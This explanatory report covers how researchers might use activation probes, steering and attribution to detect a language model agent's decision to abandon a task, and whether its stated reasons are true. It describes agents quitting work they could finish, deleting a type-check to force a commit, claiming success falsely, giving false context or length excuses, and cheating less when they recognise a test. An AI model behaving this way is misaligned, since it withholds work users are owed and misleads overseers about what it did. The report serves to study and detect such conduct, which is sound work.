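# Detecting a language model's decision to abandon a task before it gives a reason

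## What does it mean for a model to decide to quit before it says why?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. With access to tools, such as a command line or a file editor, it can work as an agent, taking an action, reading the result and then taking the next action. Agents sometimes stop partway through a job they could have continued, and they often give a reason, such as the difficulty of the task, a lack of space or a policy. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can record the numbers it computes at every step. They might be able to use these records to detect a coming stop before the model explains it, and to check whether the explanation is accurate.

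Suppose a user asks a coding agent to convert 200 files from one format to another. The agent converts 60, then writes that its context is nearly full and that the user should start a new session for the rest. But the usage log shows that the agent has used only 48,000 of the 200,000 tokens that fit in its context (a token is a word or a piece of a word). At about 800 tokens per file, the remaining 140 files would take another 112,000, leaving 40,000 unused.

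The figures are invented, but real models do behave this way. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), an engineering post by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes an Anthropic model that left tasks incomplete with plenty of room left in its context window. *Lost in Context* (2026) studies models that give up on problems they could in theory solve. Both use the term "context anxiety", which here means model output that expresses worry about running out of tokens when enough remain.

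Three questions about the file conversion are easy to confuse. Did the agent decide to stop as it wrote its message, or several files earlier? Which signals inside the model predicted the stop? Does the stated reason, meaning the explanation the model writes in its reasoning or reply, match those signals? The main candidates for the signals are length (some internal estimate of how much remains to be written), difficulty, and whatever makes a model refuse a request. An agent could decide at file 57 to stop because file 56 was a mess, but give its context as the reason at file 60.

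Here, "decide" means only that, from some token onward, the model consistently ranks one action above the others. It does not imply that the model has intentions or experiences.

### Quitting and its neighbours

A model quits when it stops a task that it could continue and that the user asked it to finish. It is hard to tell whether the model could have continued, because it didn't. One easy check is to tell it to go on. If a model that stopped before file 61 then converts it without trouble, it could have done so before. If it stops again, the check doesn't show whether it could have continued.

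Several other endings look like quitting from outside, and the logs do not always distinguish them. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, lists the values that the interface records when a model stops writing. "end_turn" marks a natural ending, and separate values mark a refusal, a token limit set by the developer and a full context window. No value marks quitting, so a quit would presumably be recorded as "end_turn", the same as a finished task.

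| Ending | In the 200-file job | Likely recorded value |
|---|---|---|
| Finish | The agent converts all 200 files | end_turn |
| Quit | It stops at 60 with room to go on | end_turn |
| Truncate | It delivers a shortened version of every file in place of the full one | end_turn |
| Fail after a full attempt | It tries every file, and 140 will not open | end_turn |
| Refuse | It declines because of what the files contain | refusal, or end_turn |
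| Hit a real limit | The text breaks off in the middle of a file | max_tokens or model_context_window_exceeded |

The refusal row has two entries because Anthropic attributes the "refusal" value to safety classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and replies. A model that declines in its own words would probably end its turn normally. A researcher can remove the real cut-offs from a set of logs automatically, but has to inspect the task and the output to tell a quit from other natural endings.

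A related behaviour is bailing, which means leaving a conversation when someone has explicitly offered the option. Bailing is easy to study because the model leaves by using a button or a fixed phrase, so there is no doubt about whether it took the option. The agent with the 200 files was not offered a way to leave. Most of the experiments relevant to quitting measured bailing or some other substitute, such as the decision to call a tool or to stay silent. Their results apply to quitting only to the extent that the substitute and quitting share a mechanism.

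### Where a decision could sit inside the model

The context window is all the text a model can refer to while it writes, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives sizes of 200,000 or one million tokens, depending on the Claude model. Instructions, tool results and the model's own reasoning all take up space. Every response includes a count of the tokens used, so anyone with the log can check a claim that the context is full.

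The model may have no count of the tokens it has left. According to Anthropic, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 automatically receive a running count, though developers can give some other models an explicit token budget. Without either, a model that writes "my context is nearly full" is estimating.

Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of neural networks, describe the two parts of a standard layer. Attention carries information from one token position to another. The second part, a small network called an MLP, transforms the information at each position. Each part reads the vector and adds its output to it. This running vector is the residual stream, and leaving out some rescaling,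 its value after layer ℓ is a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector the model computes at a given layer and token, and h stands for one such vector.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. It stops a task through this same process. After file 60, the next few tokens start either a command to convert file 61 or a closing message to the user.

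In the usual language model design, the computation at each token uses only that token and earlier ones. An activation recorded at file 50 therefore cannot be affected by a sentence the model writes after file 60. Without this property, it would be hard to test whether the model decided to quit before it said why.

Chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before an answer or an action, complicates the timing. The excuse may appear there long before the user sees it, and the preference may form before the reasoning mentions it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) addresses this difficulty, since a final answer doesn't show when the model came to prefer it. The paper fixes a short list of possible answers, computes the probability that the model gives to each at every point in the text, and looks for the point where the preference stabilises. *The belief-action gap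 in language model agents* (2026) likewise separates the point where an agent commits to an action from the point where its reasoning first mentions one.

In the file job, the model can either stop or go on. Suppose the probability of stopping is 0.3 after file 50, 0.6 after file 52, 0.4 after file 54, and above 0.5 at every point from file 57 onward. The commitment point is the token after which the preferred action no longer changes, so it falls at file 57. The crossing at file 52 does not count because the preference later reversed. If the model first mentions a full context at file 60, the commitment comes three files before the explanation. A researcher can locate this point only after the run is over, because at file 57 nothing distinguishes a lasting preference from one that is about to reverse.

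*When Does a Language Model Commit?* also argues that researchers must define commitment from the model's own probabilities before testing whether it can be detected from the activations. Otherwise, "the decision" would be defined as whatever the detection method picks up.

### Probes, steering and attribution

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that reads one property from activations. To build one for quitting, a researcher collects activations from runs that ended in a quit and runs that did not, then fits the weights w and the offset b in

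p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

To compute w·h, the probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function maps that total to a value between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 gives p = 0.5 and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. The output p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the run will end in a quit.

Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When the event is rare, a probe can have a high AUROC even though most of its alarms are false. For example, if 10 of 1,000 runs end in a quit, and the probe flags 8 of those 10 and a tenth of the other 990, then 99 of its 107 alarms are false.

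A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract information about the coming stop, but not that the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads, and that a probe can detect something that only correlates with the property of interest. A probe for quitting might, for example, be detecting the number of files. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which a researcher then tests by intervening on the model.

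Two controls rule out some simpler explanations. A text baseline is a predictor that uses only the visible text, so any advantage the probe has over it comes from the activations. A within-task comparison compares runs of the same task, so task difficulty cannot explain the result.

Steering is the simplest intervention. The researcher adds a chosen direction v to the activation while the model is running and watches whether its behaviour changes:

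h' = h + αv, where v = mean(h in runs that quit) − mean(h in runs that went on)

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. If v affects quitting, a positive α should make the agent stop sooner and a negative one should keep it working. The same method can produce a refusal direction if we compare refused and accepted requests instead of the two groups of runs. A probe's weights w can also serve as v.

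If steering along the direction consistently changes behaviour, that is evidence that the direction influences whether the model stops, which a probe alone cannot provide. How it does so remains unclear. The difference of means picks up everything that distinguishes the two groups of runs, so if the quitting runs happened to contain longer files, v also includes file length. Barez and colleagues add that steering can shift several features at once, or produce the behaviour through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. A failed steering attempt does not rule out the signal's involvement either, because steering vectors are more reliable for some behaviours and datasets than for others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) investigates this problem.

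Attribution runs in the opposite direction, from an output back to its sources. It estimates how much each internal component contributed to a particular output. The researcher first picks a score M, for instance the model's score for the first token of a closing message minus its score for the first token of the next command. The contribution of a component c is then

s_c = M(normal run) − M(run with c's activation replaced)

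The replacement usually comes from a comparison run on an altered input. Replacing components one at a time is slow in a large model, so many methods estimate the same difference from gradients, which measure how fast M changes as an activation changes. The estimate can miss effects that arise only when components act together. A more basic limitation for studying quitting is that most methods that trace an output through the network explain a single token, as Barez and colleagues note, while a preference for stopping that builds up over ten files is spread across thousands of tokens.

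The components can also be features, which are internal directions or units that respond to a recognisable concept, rather than whole layers. Researchers commonly find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each activation as h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and the entries of z measure how active each one is. A penalty during training keeps most entries of z at zero, so only a few features account for any one activation. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In the file job, they might hope to find a feature for "running out of room". But the labels are interpretations, and Barez and colleagues warn that a second training run from a different random start can yield a substantially different set of features.

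### Predicting, causing and explaining a stop

A signal can predict that a model will quit without causing it to quit. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measure this difference for a simpler decision, whether a model answers "True" or "False". For each feature, they compute how strongly a probe reads it (w·d, where w is the probe's weight vector and d is the feature's direction) and how sensitive the model's answer is to it. A feature can score high on the first measure and low on the second. They then subtract features from the activation and check whether the answer flips, which is the only one of these steps that tests whether the answer depends on those features.

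Suppose we run the same test on the agent with 200 files. A length feature predicts the stop very well, but when a researcher removes that feature, the agent still stops at file 60. A difficulty feature predicts the stop less well, but when the researcher removes it, the agent carries on to file 200. The length feature would then be useful for predicting the stop, even though difficulty is what helps cause it. The agent's message about its context would match the length feature, so it would leave out the cause that the test found.

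The usage log alone cannot establish whether the agent's message is true. The log shows that the context was not nearly full, but the agent may have stopped because it mistakenly estimated that little room remained. In that case, the message misstates how full the context was but correctly identifies why the agent stopped. Conversely, an agent that correctly reports that it is close to its limit may have stopped because the next file was difficult. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to measure the agent's internal estimate and test whether changing it affects the decision to stop.

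## When do models abandon tasks, and what reasons do they give?

Most of what researchers know about when and why models abandon tasks comes from the models' outputs, not their internals. Researchers count the runs that stop early and read the message the model wrote as it stopped. Models commonly stop early in some settings, and a simple check against the task often contradicts the reasons they give.

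### Quitting as the workload grows

A forum post, *separating cheating and aversion in task gaming*, measured quitting from the files a model left behind, without relying on what the model wrote. The model, Qwen-3-Coder-30B, had to install an automatic check on a small Python package and then commit its work (save it to the project's history). The check runs mypy, which finds inconsistent data types in code, and blocks the commit if mypy finds any errors. The prompt told the model to fix any errors that came up. The experimenters varied the number of errors already in the package (10, 51 or 258) and ran the model 100 times at each level.

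| Type errors | Runs that ended without a commit | Of those, runs with no repair at all | Median steps before stopping | Honest commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 56 | 15 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 17 | 0 |

Almost all the other runs committed by getting round the check, for instance by deleting it.

With 258 errors instead of 10, the number of runs that ended without a commit rose only from 58 to 76, but how they ended changed much more. With 10 errors, nearly all of these runs had tried to repair something first, so many are closer to failed attempts than to quits. With 258 errors, most stopped without fixing any. The model could not have fixed all 258 within the 100 steps each run was allowed, but it could have continued, and it typically stopped after 17.

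In one run with 258 errors, the model installed the check, which then blocked its commit. It wrote to the user that the block was "exactly what we wanted". In another run, it wrote that the existing errors were not part of the requirements, although the prompt included an instruction to fix them. The model did not cite length or difficulty, and it reported success in both runs, so searching the logs for excuses would miss them.

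The experimenters then added a paragraph about grading to the 258-error prompt. They promised credit only for a clean commit in one version and in proportion to the errors fixed in the other, though neither reward was real. Under all-or-nothing grading, 1 run in 100 started a repair and checked it with mypy. Under proportional grading, 41 did, and 18 runs were still repairing when they ran out of steps. So the model could start the work it had usually skipped. None of these runs finished. The results list one run as having reduced the 258 errors to one, but that was a syntax error. Mypy normally stops checking when it finds a syntax error, so other errors probably remained.

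When explaining what it did, the model seldom mentioned the grading, even though changing the grading scheme in the prompt shifted its behaviour by 40 percentage points. It mentioned grading in 7 of the 100 runs with proportional credit and in 19 of the 100 with all-or-nothing credit.

The post interprets the quitting as a reflex in which the model reacts to the raw error count without estimating the work involved. The absence of an estimate in the output is weak support for this, since the model writes no chain of thought and could form an estimate without writing it down. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the error count from that of the true workload, because each error takes about one line to repair.

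### Stated worry about length

*Lost in Context* starts from the model's stated reason instead. It tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 4,095 for twelve. The procedure is the same at every size, so adding disks mainly makes the answer longer, and a researcher can work out whether a given answer would fit in the space available.

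The paper describes 30 problems at each size from 2 to 12 disks, but according to an appendix, the researchers did not run the puzzles with 9 and 11 disks, which left 270 problems. Six models gave 1,620 responses to these problems, of which 1,585 were usable.

Other language models read each model's reasoning and counted statements that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write out. The paper then divides the failures into "anxiety-driven" ones, in which the model abandons the task and claims it lacks the resources, and "capability-driven" ones, in which it attempts the task and gets it wrong.

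| Model | Anxiety-driven share of failures | Output limit (tokens) | Approximate length of a 12-disk answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 64,000 | 102,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 60,000 | 53,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 60,000 | 53,000 |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% | 128,000 | 53,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 64,000 | 102,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 65,536 | 53,000 |

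The last column multiplies 4,095 moves by the paper's estimates of 25 tokens per move for Claude models and 13 for the others. The results undercut the claim that every problem fits within every model's limit. If either Claude model said that it could not write out the 12-disk answer, it was correct, and stopping there did not amount to abandoning the task. This could matter a good deal for Claude Sonnet 3.7, because 12-disk puzzles make up about a third of its failures, going by the paper's accuracy figures. If the judges put all of these failures in the anxiety-driven group, they would make up nearly half of that group.

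With ten disks, the answer takes about 26,000 tokens on a Claude model and fits easily, so the same complaint would be false.

The accuracy figures also have problems and are best read as approximate. They show Claude Sonnet 4.5 solving 2% of the 12-disk puzzles, which would require answers well over its limit. A score of 2% is also impossible on 30 problems, since one correct answer would be 3.3%.

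The judges add more uncertainty. They are instructed to count phrases about length, not to decide whether the model stopped. Three people also labelled a sample of 50 reasoning traces. Their agreement with one another was 0.48, and the judges' agreement with them was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges flagged 21.2% of the traces in which the people found no worry about length, and missed 20.0% of those in which they found it. If that false-alarm rate held for every model, the judges would flag about a fifth of the traces from a model that never mentioned length. That is more than they flagged for any of the bottom three models in the table, so the order of those three means little. The gap between 73.4% and 5.1% is too wide to dismiss for the same reason.

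### Does the worry cause the failure?

To separate the worry from the difficulty of the puzzle, *Lost in Context* fits a regression:

accuracy = α + β · worry + (constant for the model) + (constant for the number of disks) + error

The estimate of β is −0.153, meaning that responses containing the worry were 15.3 percentage points less accurate after adjusting for each model's average accuracy and each puzzle size's average difficulty. The paper describes this as the effect of context anxiety on accuracy, but a run could go wrong first and the model could express worry about length afterwards. Because the regression adds a constant for each model to a constant for each size, it also cannot represent a model that matches the others on small puzzles but falls behind on large ones. Comparing each model's responses with and without the worry on the same task would be a stricter test.

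The token counts don't fit the paper's explanation very well either. The paper proposes that models overestimate the length of the answer and stop before making a genuine attempt, which should produce short runs. But wrong answers that contained the worry used more tokens than wrong answers without it. The models may have reasoned at length and then declined to write out the moves, or the worry may have been more common on larger puzzles. Correct answers with the worry were also 54% longer than those without it.

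On a second task, finding the shortest path through grids from 5×5 to 12×12, responses with the worry were again less accurate, but the correct ones were now shorter than those without it, rather than longer. The paper nonetheless presents the two sets of results as alike. Its estimate that the largest grid needs about 6,900 output tokens is also doubtful, because it assumes the model redraws the whole grid after every move. The prompt requires only one short line per move, or about 24 lines, so a complaint about length on this task has almost no basis.

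The most direct evidence for a mistaken sense of length is a comparison of estimated and actual tokens:

T = estimated tokens / actual tokens

When responses contained the worry, the model overestimated their token count by about 24%. When they did not, it underestimated the count by about 19%. But the researchers got these estimates by showing the model the finished solution and asking how many tokens it contained. The worry is therefore associated with overcounting existing text. This result does not show that the model forecast too high a count before it stopped, and the paper did not look at activations.

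The researchers also tried to reduce the worry through further training. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on several models' reasoning, using only correct solutions in which the judges found no complaint about length. The training examples had even numbers of disks and the test puzzles had odd numbers. The rate of detected worry fell from 5% to 2% with three disks, from 28% to 12% with five, and from 63% to 34% with seven.

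Accuracy barely improved. With seven disks it went from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more puzzle out of 30, and with five disks it rose by two puzzles. If quitting had been the main obstacle at seven disks, halving the complaints should have helped more. The filter also removed the statements that the judges look for, so the model may partly have learned to leave them out. Its behaviour may have changed too, since the retrained model produced up to 38,000 tokens of reasoning even when it failed. A control model, trained on correct solutions without the filter, solved only 14 of the 30 five-disk puzzles, compared with 23 for the original model and 25 for the one trained on filtered reasoning. The choice of training examples therefore made a difference, but we can't tell from this experiment whether the worry in them or some other property was responsible.

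### Changing how much room there appears to be

Cognition came closer to testing the cause, though in a product rather than an experiment. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated that it was near the end of its context window, it summarised its progress, took shortcuts and sometimes left tasks incomplete. Instructions at the start of the prompt did not prevent this, and the engineers had to repeat them at the end. Switching to a version with a one-million-token window while capping actual use at 200,000 tokens worked well. The model could use no more tokens than before, but its window appeared to it to be far larger, and according to Cognition it then behaved normally.

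This suggests that the amount of context space the model appeared to have left influenced the stops. It does not prove it, because Cognition gives no counts and the long-window version may have differed in other ways. The company also found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and stated its wrong figures very precisely. Both this error and overcounting the length of an answer, as in the Hanoi responses, would make a task look less likely to fit.

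Before the model stopped, it also wrote more notes to itself as its context window filled, sometimes using more tokens on summaries than on the problem, and became more cautious about running several tools at once. A text baseline could detect these changes.

Late in 2026, researchers at Nvidia observed something similar in a decision that does not end the task. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let four models decide when to compact their context, replacing part of the history with a summary to free up space. The models had a live indicator of how full the context was. When told to consider compacting only at 85%, most waited until about that point. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 first compacted at a median of 29% of a 128,000-token budget and Claude Opus 5.5 at 16%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so at 40% of a 256,000-token budget. GPT-6.1 Sol's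 timing changed less.

Devoto and colleagues call this context anxiety, but they measured when the models compacted, not whether they expressed worry. The models could see the indicator, so misjudging how full the context was is not the obvious explanation. Compacting early is also not always a mistake. At a budget of 32,000 tokens, Kimi K3 scored slightly higher when it managed its own context than when the surrounding software did so automatically, and it processed 41% fewer input tokens. But at budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek without the timing instruction scored about 8 points below the automatic method.

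The researchers suggest that training explains this behaviour. Kimi K3's developers penalised overly long runs during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and this may have taught the model to save tokens even when it has plenty. The study did not test this. If this explanation is right, a model could stop early because short runs earned more reward, without any internal estimate that space is short. "I am running out of room" would then be a plausible reason to write, but would have little to do with why the model stopped.

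Claude Opus 5.5 came nearer to quitting than the other three models. When the context approached a 64,000-token limit and a warning appeared, it usually gave its final answer even though it could have continued, while the others mostly compacted the context and carried on. Some of its answers may have been complete, and the warning was accurate, so not all of these endings can be counted as quits.

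### Graders, stopping rules and newer models

Another proposed cause is the model's guess about how its work will be graded. *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* draws on an experiment in which OpenAI's o3, or a model like it, learned to code through reinforcement learning without safety training. Later versions increasingly did what they thought the grader wanted, even when the user or developer wanted something else. That experiment measured deference to a grader, not quitting. The type-error task links grading to quitting more directly, since the same model fixed far more errors in the same files when the prompt promised credit for each fix. It fixed almost none under the all-or-nothing prompt, which also mentioned a grader, so mentioning a grader was not enough.

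Some excuses contradict what the agent has just established. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has described agents that check a stopping rule, find that it is not met, and stop anyway with an excuse. This is an observation, not a measured rate. Such runs would be useful for studying quitting because the agent has already written that it should not stop, so ignorance of the rule cannot explain why it did.

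The problem appears to persist in models released in November 2026. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026), a press article, cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's safety and performance report on the model. The article reports that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. This figure is second-hand, and it does not show why the model stopped or whether it could have run an experiment in every test. Kowalski also distinguishes quitting early from two limits that can look like sabotage, one hidden in June and the other disclosed in November.

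Measured rates may also depend on whether the model can tell that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (Goodhart Labs, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. These results concern cheating in a single environment, and peralice calls them tentative. If models also quit less often when they can tell they are being tested, laboratory tests could find less quitting than users do.

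The final message can also be unreliable in its details. In some of the shortcut runs, Fable 5.2 reported numbers that differed slightly from the ones in its code, but enough to change what the solution did. At first, peralice believed the model's account and suspected a bug in the grader.

### Checking the stated reason

Some of the reasons models give for abandoning a task are easy to check, such as a full context window. Others, most clearly fatigue, barely have a literal meaning. A model has no body that could tire, although a long history can make it harder for the model to find and use relevant information. Users have also reported chatbots telling them to go to sleep, but these remarks are unexplained and may have nothing to do with quitting.

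| Stated reason | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| "My context is nearly full" | The usage log shows too little room for the remaining work |
| "The answer is too long to write out" | The full answer exceeds the output limit, as with 12 disks on the Claude models |
| "This is too difficult" | The model still fails when told to continue, with enough time and space |
| "The task is complete" | Nothing the user asked for is left to do |
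| "I have reached the stopping point" | The stopping rule in the instructions is met |
| "A policy prevents me from continuing" | A real rule covers the remaining work |
| "I am tired" | Nothing in the literal sense; at most, the model's performance has dropped measurably over the session |

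## How is a probe for the decision to quit built and checked?

No research paper appears to describe a probe trained on a model's decision to quit, although AI companies may have built one for safety reports or internal work. Researchers have built probes for related purposes. Esakkiraja, Rajeswar and colleagues (2026) decoded a model's decision to call a tool, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predicted whether an agent's run would fail, which can happen even if the agent keeps working to the end. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a probe that causes the model to stop by cutting off its reasoning when a question seems unanswerable.

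*Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) comes closest because it studies stopping itself. The researchers trained small networks to copy a sequence a given number of times and then output an end marker. The networks' internal states came to depend on how many copies were left, regardless of the total requested. When the researchers shifted a recurrent network's state to match having one fewer copy left, it stopped one copy early, and its output matched the shortened target in 94.4% of new sequences. But these networks are far simpler than a language model, and they normally stop because they have finished the task.

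A probe for quitting would have to combine methods from this related work. The agent with 200 files to convert can serve as the example.

### Choosing tasks and sampling runs

The tasks must be ones the model can finish, because otherwise stopping may be the right choice. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents in environments where they couldn't finish the task without outside help. They scored each action relative to the step where evidence of this appeared, so handing the task back too early counted differently from handing it back once the agent was stuck. If a training set mixes possible and impossible tasks, a probe can score well by recognising the impossible ones. The simplest way to show that a model can finish a task is to find another run in which it did.

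The researcher therefore needs many runs of each task, with random sampling switched on so that they differ. If the model quits a task with probability q, the chance that r runs include both a quit and some other ending is

1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r

A within-task comparison can only use tasks that the model quits in some runs and not in others. If the model quits a task with probability q = 0.15, four runs will include both outcomes 48% of the time, and ten runs will include both 80% of the time.

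Mixed outcomes are common for some other decisions. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt in tests of six behaviours, including refusal and flattery of the user (*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, 2026). Between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes, depending on the model and the test.

### Labelling the runs

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) formally defines premature termination as a run whose last output does not meet the end requirements of the task. This definition is useful as a first filter, but it also includes refusals and runs where the model tried and failed. A fuller scheme applies several yes-or-no questions in order and stops at the first "yes".

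| Question about the run | Label |
|---|---|
| Did a token limit, a crash or the user end it? | Exclude |
| Does the output meet every requirement? | Finished |
| Did the model decline because of what the request contains? | Refused |
| Did it attempt every part and get some wrong? | Failed |
| Did it cover every part in shortened form? | Truncated |
| Did it leave parts undone that it could have done? | Quit |

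Truncation is easiest to label when the prompt has countable requirements. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) uses prompts that list several sub-topics or set a word count, so a researcher can count the sub-topics or words missing from the answer.

A case in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) fits the last row of the table well. Qwen3.7-max had a multi-stage research task it could have completed. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had produced a hypothesis but had run no experiments. It wrote that it was stopping and was ready for the next instruction, then ended its turn normally.

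The label should not depend on the reason the model gives. If annotators labeled quits by looking for phrases such as "my context is nearly full", the probe would learn to predict those phrases. The annotators would also miss quits like those in the type-error experiment, where the model reported success.

A probe trained only on quit and finished runs, which give the cleanest contrast, may detect that something is going wrong in general rather than the decision to quit. If failed and refused runs score as high as quit runs, the probe has not isolated quitting.

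### Saving activations before the first hint

Annotators next mark the first token that suggests the model may quit. This may be part of a remark in the chain of thought or a change in behaviour, such as the extra notes that Cognition's agent wrote as its context filled. The probe must use only activations from before that token, because later ones can reflect the model's written explanation.

Activations from immediately before the hint cause a different problem, because a model must compute a word before writing it. A probe placed just before "I'll stop here" may detect the coming phrase even if the model decided to quit much earlier or hasn't yet settled on quitting. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) measured this effect on reasoning puzzles with several named candidates. They used a probe to identify the model's final answer from its activations,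 a task on which guessing would be right about 18% of the time.

| Distance before the model writes its answer in the conclusion | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 18.2% |
| 4 tokens | 39.3% |
| 1 token | 85.7% |

Han and colleagues then probed the activations at the token just before the model named a wrong candidate. A probe for the candidate about to be named was right 96.6% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time. But with another model on multiple-choice questions, and a probe that used all the reasoning so far, the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate. A researcher studying quitting would therefore have to test the probe at several distances from the hint. A probe that scores high one token before the hint but at chance sixteen tokens before the hint would be poor evidence of an earlier decision.

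Training a probe only on text in which the behaviour has already appeared does not work well either. Kortukov and colleagues trained one probe on activations from final answers and another on activations from every sentence of the response. The final-answer probe was clearly worse at predicting the outcome from the reasoning, though the gap was smaller near the end. To label the intermediate sentences, they had the model continue from each one ten times and recorded how often the behaviour followed. With the same method, file 50 would get a label of 0.3 if the model quit in three of ten continuations. This takes a lot of compute, because every labelled point needs ten more runs to completion.

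Finished runs contain no hint, so the researcher has to choose comparable points in them. If the researcher takes an activation from just after file 50 in a quitting run, they should also take one from just after file 50 in a finished run of the same task. They should not take both from the halfway point, which would be file 30 in a run that quits at file 60 but file 100 in a finished run. The probe could then separate the two by estimating how many files the agent had converted.

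In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) measured this leak in a system that predicts failure from agents' logs. The system's AUROC was 0.63 when it predicted a quarter of the way through each run, and 0.57 when it predicted after a fixed number of turns that gave it about as much of the log. Predicting from the run's final length alone, which nobody knows while the agent is still working, gave an AUROC of 0.61.

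### Fitting the probe and splitting the data

The researcher fits a separate probe for each layer and each checkpoint. An activation in even a small model can contain 2,048 numbers, so with a few hundred runs some set of weights will separate almost any labels perfectly, including random ones. Regularisation counters this by penalising large weights. The fit minimises

J = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (α/2) ‖w‖²

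where N is the number of training examples, y is 1 for a quit and 0 otherwise, and p is the probe's estimate. The first term is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second grows with the weights, and α sets how much it counts.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) describe a complete version of this method for a different outcome. They copied activations from a model's chain of thought into a run where the same model had to answer immediately, and trained probes to predict which copies would produce the correct answer. They divided the questions into five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four. To choose α, they split those four groups again, so the group being scored did not influence the choice. They also rescaled each number in the activation to a mean of 0 and a standard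 deviation of 1, because the penalty would otherwise affect numbers on different scales unequally.

A study of quitting would put all runs of a task in either the training set or the test set, since runs of one task resemble each other. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could identify the code repository an agent was working on from its activations with an AUROC of up to 1.00. Suppose the model quits in nine of ten runs of one task, and seven of the ten are in the training set. The probe could then predict quits in the other three by recognising the task, without detecting anything specific to those runs.

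The rescaling and any compression of the activations to fewer dimensions must also be computed from the training data alone. If the test runs influenced the compression, they would affect which directions the probe could use. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, follows this rule when training probes to predict whether a model will refuse a question or make up an answer.

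Test data can also leak in when the layer is chosen by its test score. If 29 layers held no information about quitting and their test scores varied independently around 0.5, the best score would on average be about two standard errors above 0.5. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real bias is smaller, but Kazei still warns against reading much into margins of a couple of percentage points. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) avoids this bias by selecting one combination of layer and token position before using the test set, and then using the test set only once.

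Researchers need to test which layer works best for this probe, because the best layer from a study of refusal may not be the best for quitting. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built probes for deception, flattery and awareness of high stakes in one model. They found that the best layer, and the best way of combining activations from several tokens, depended on the behaviour and the data.

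Fewer than a thousand training examples may be enough, as they often were for probes that predict other behaviours in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025). But if the model quits in 15% of runs, a thousand examples would include only about 150 quits.

### Scoring a probe when quits are uncommon

If 150 of 1,000 runs end in a quit and the other 850 continue to the end, a probe that always predicts "continue" is 85% accurate but never detects a quit. Its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because it gives every run the same score and ties count as half.

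AUROC can be worked out by hand for a small set of runs:

| Run | Outcome | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Quit | 0.80 |
| B | Continued | 0.60 |
| C | Quit | 0.45 |
| D | Continued | 0.40 |
| E | Continued | 0.30 |
| F | Continued | 0.10 |

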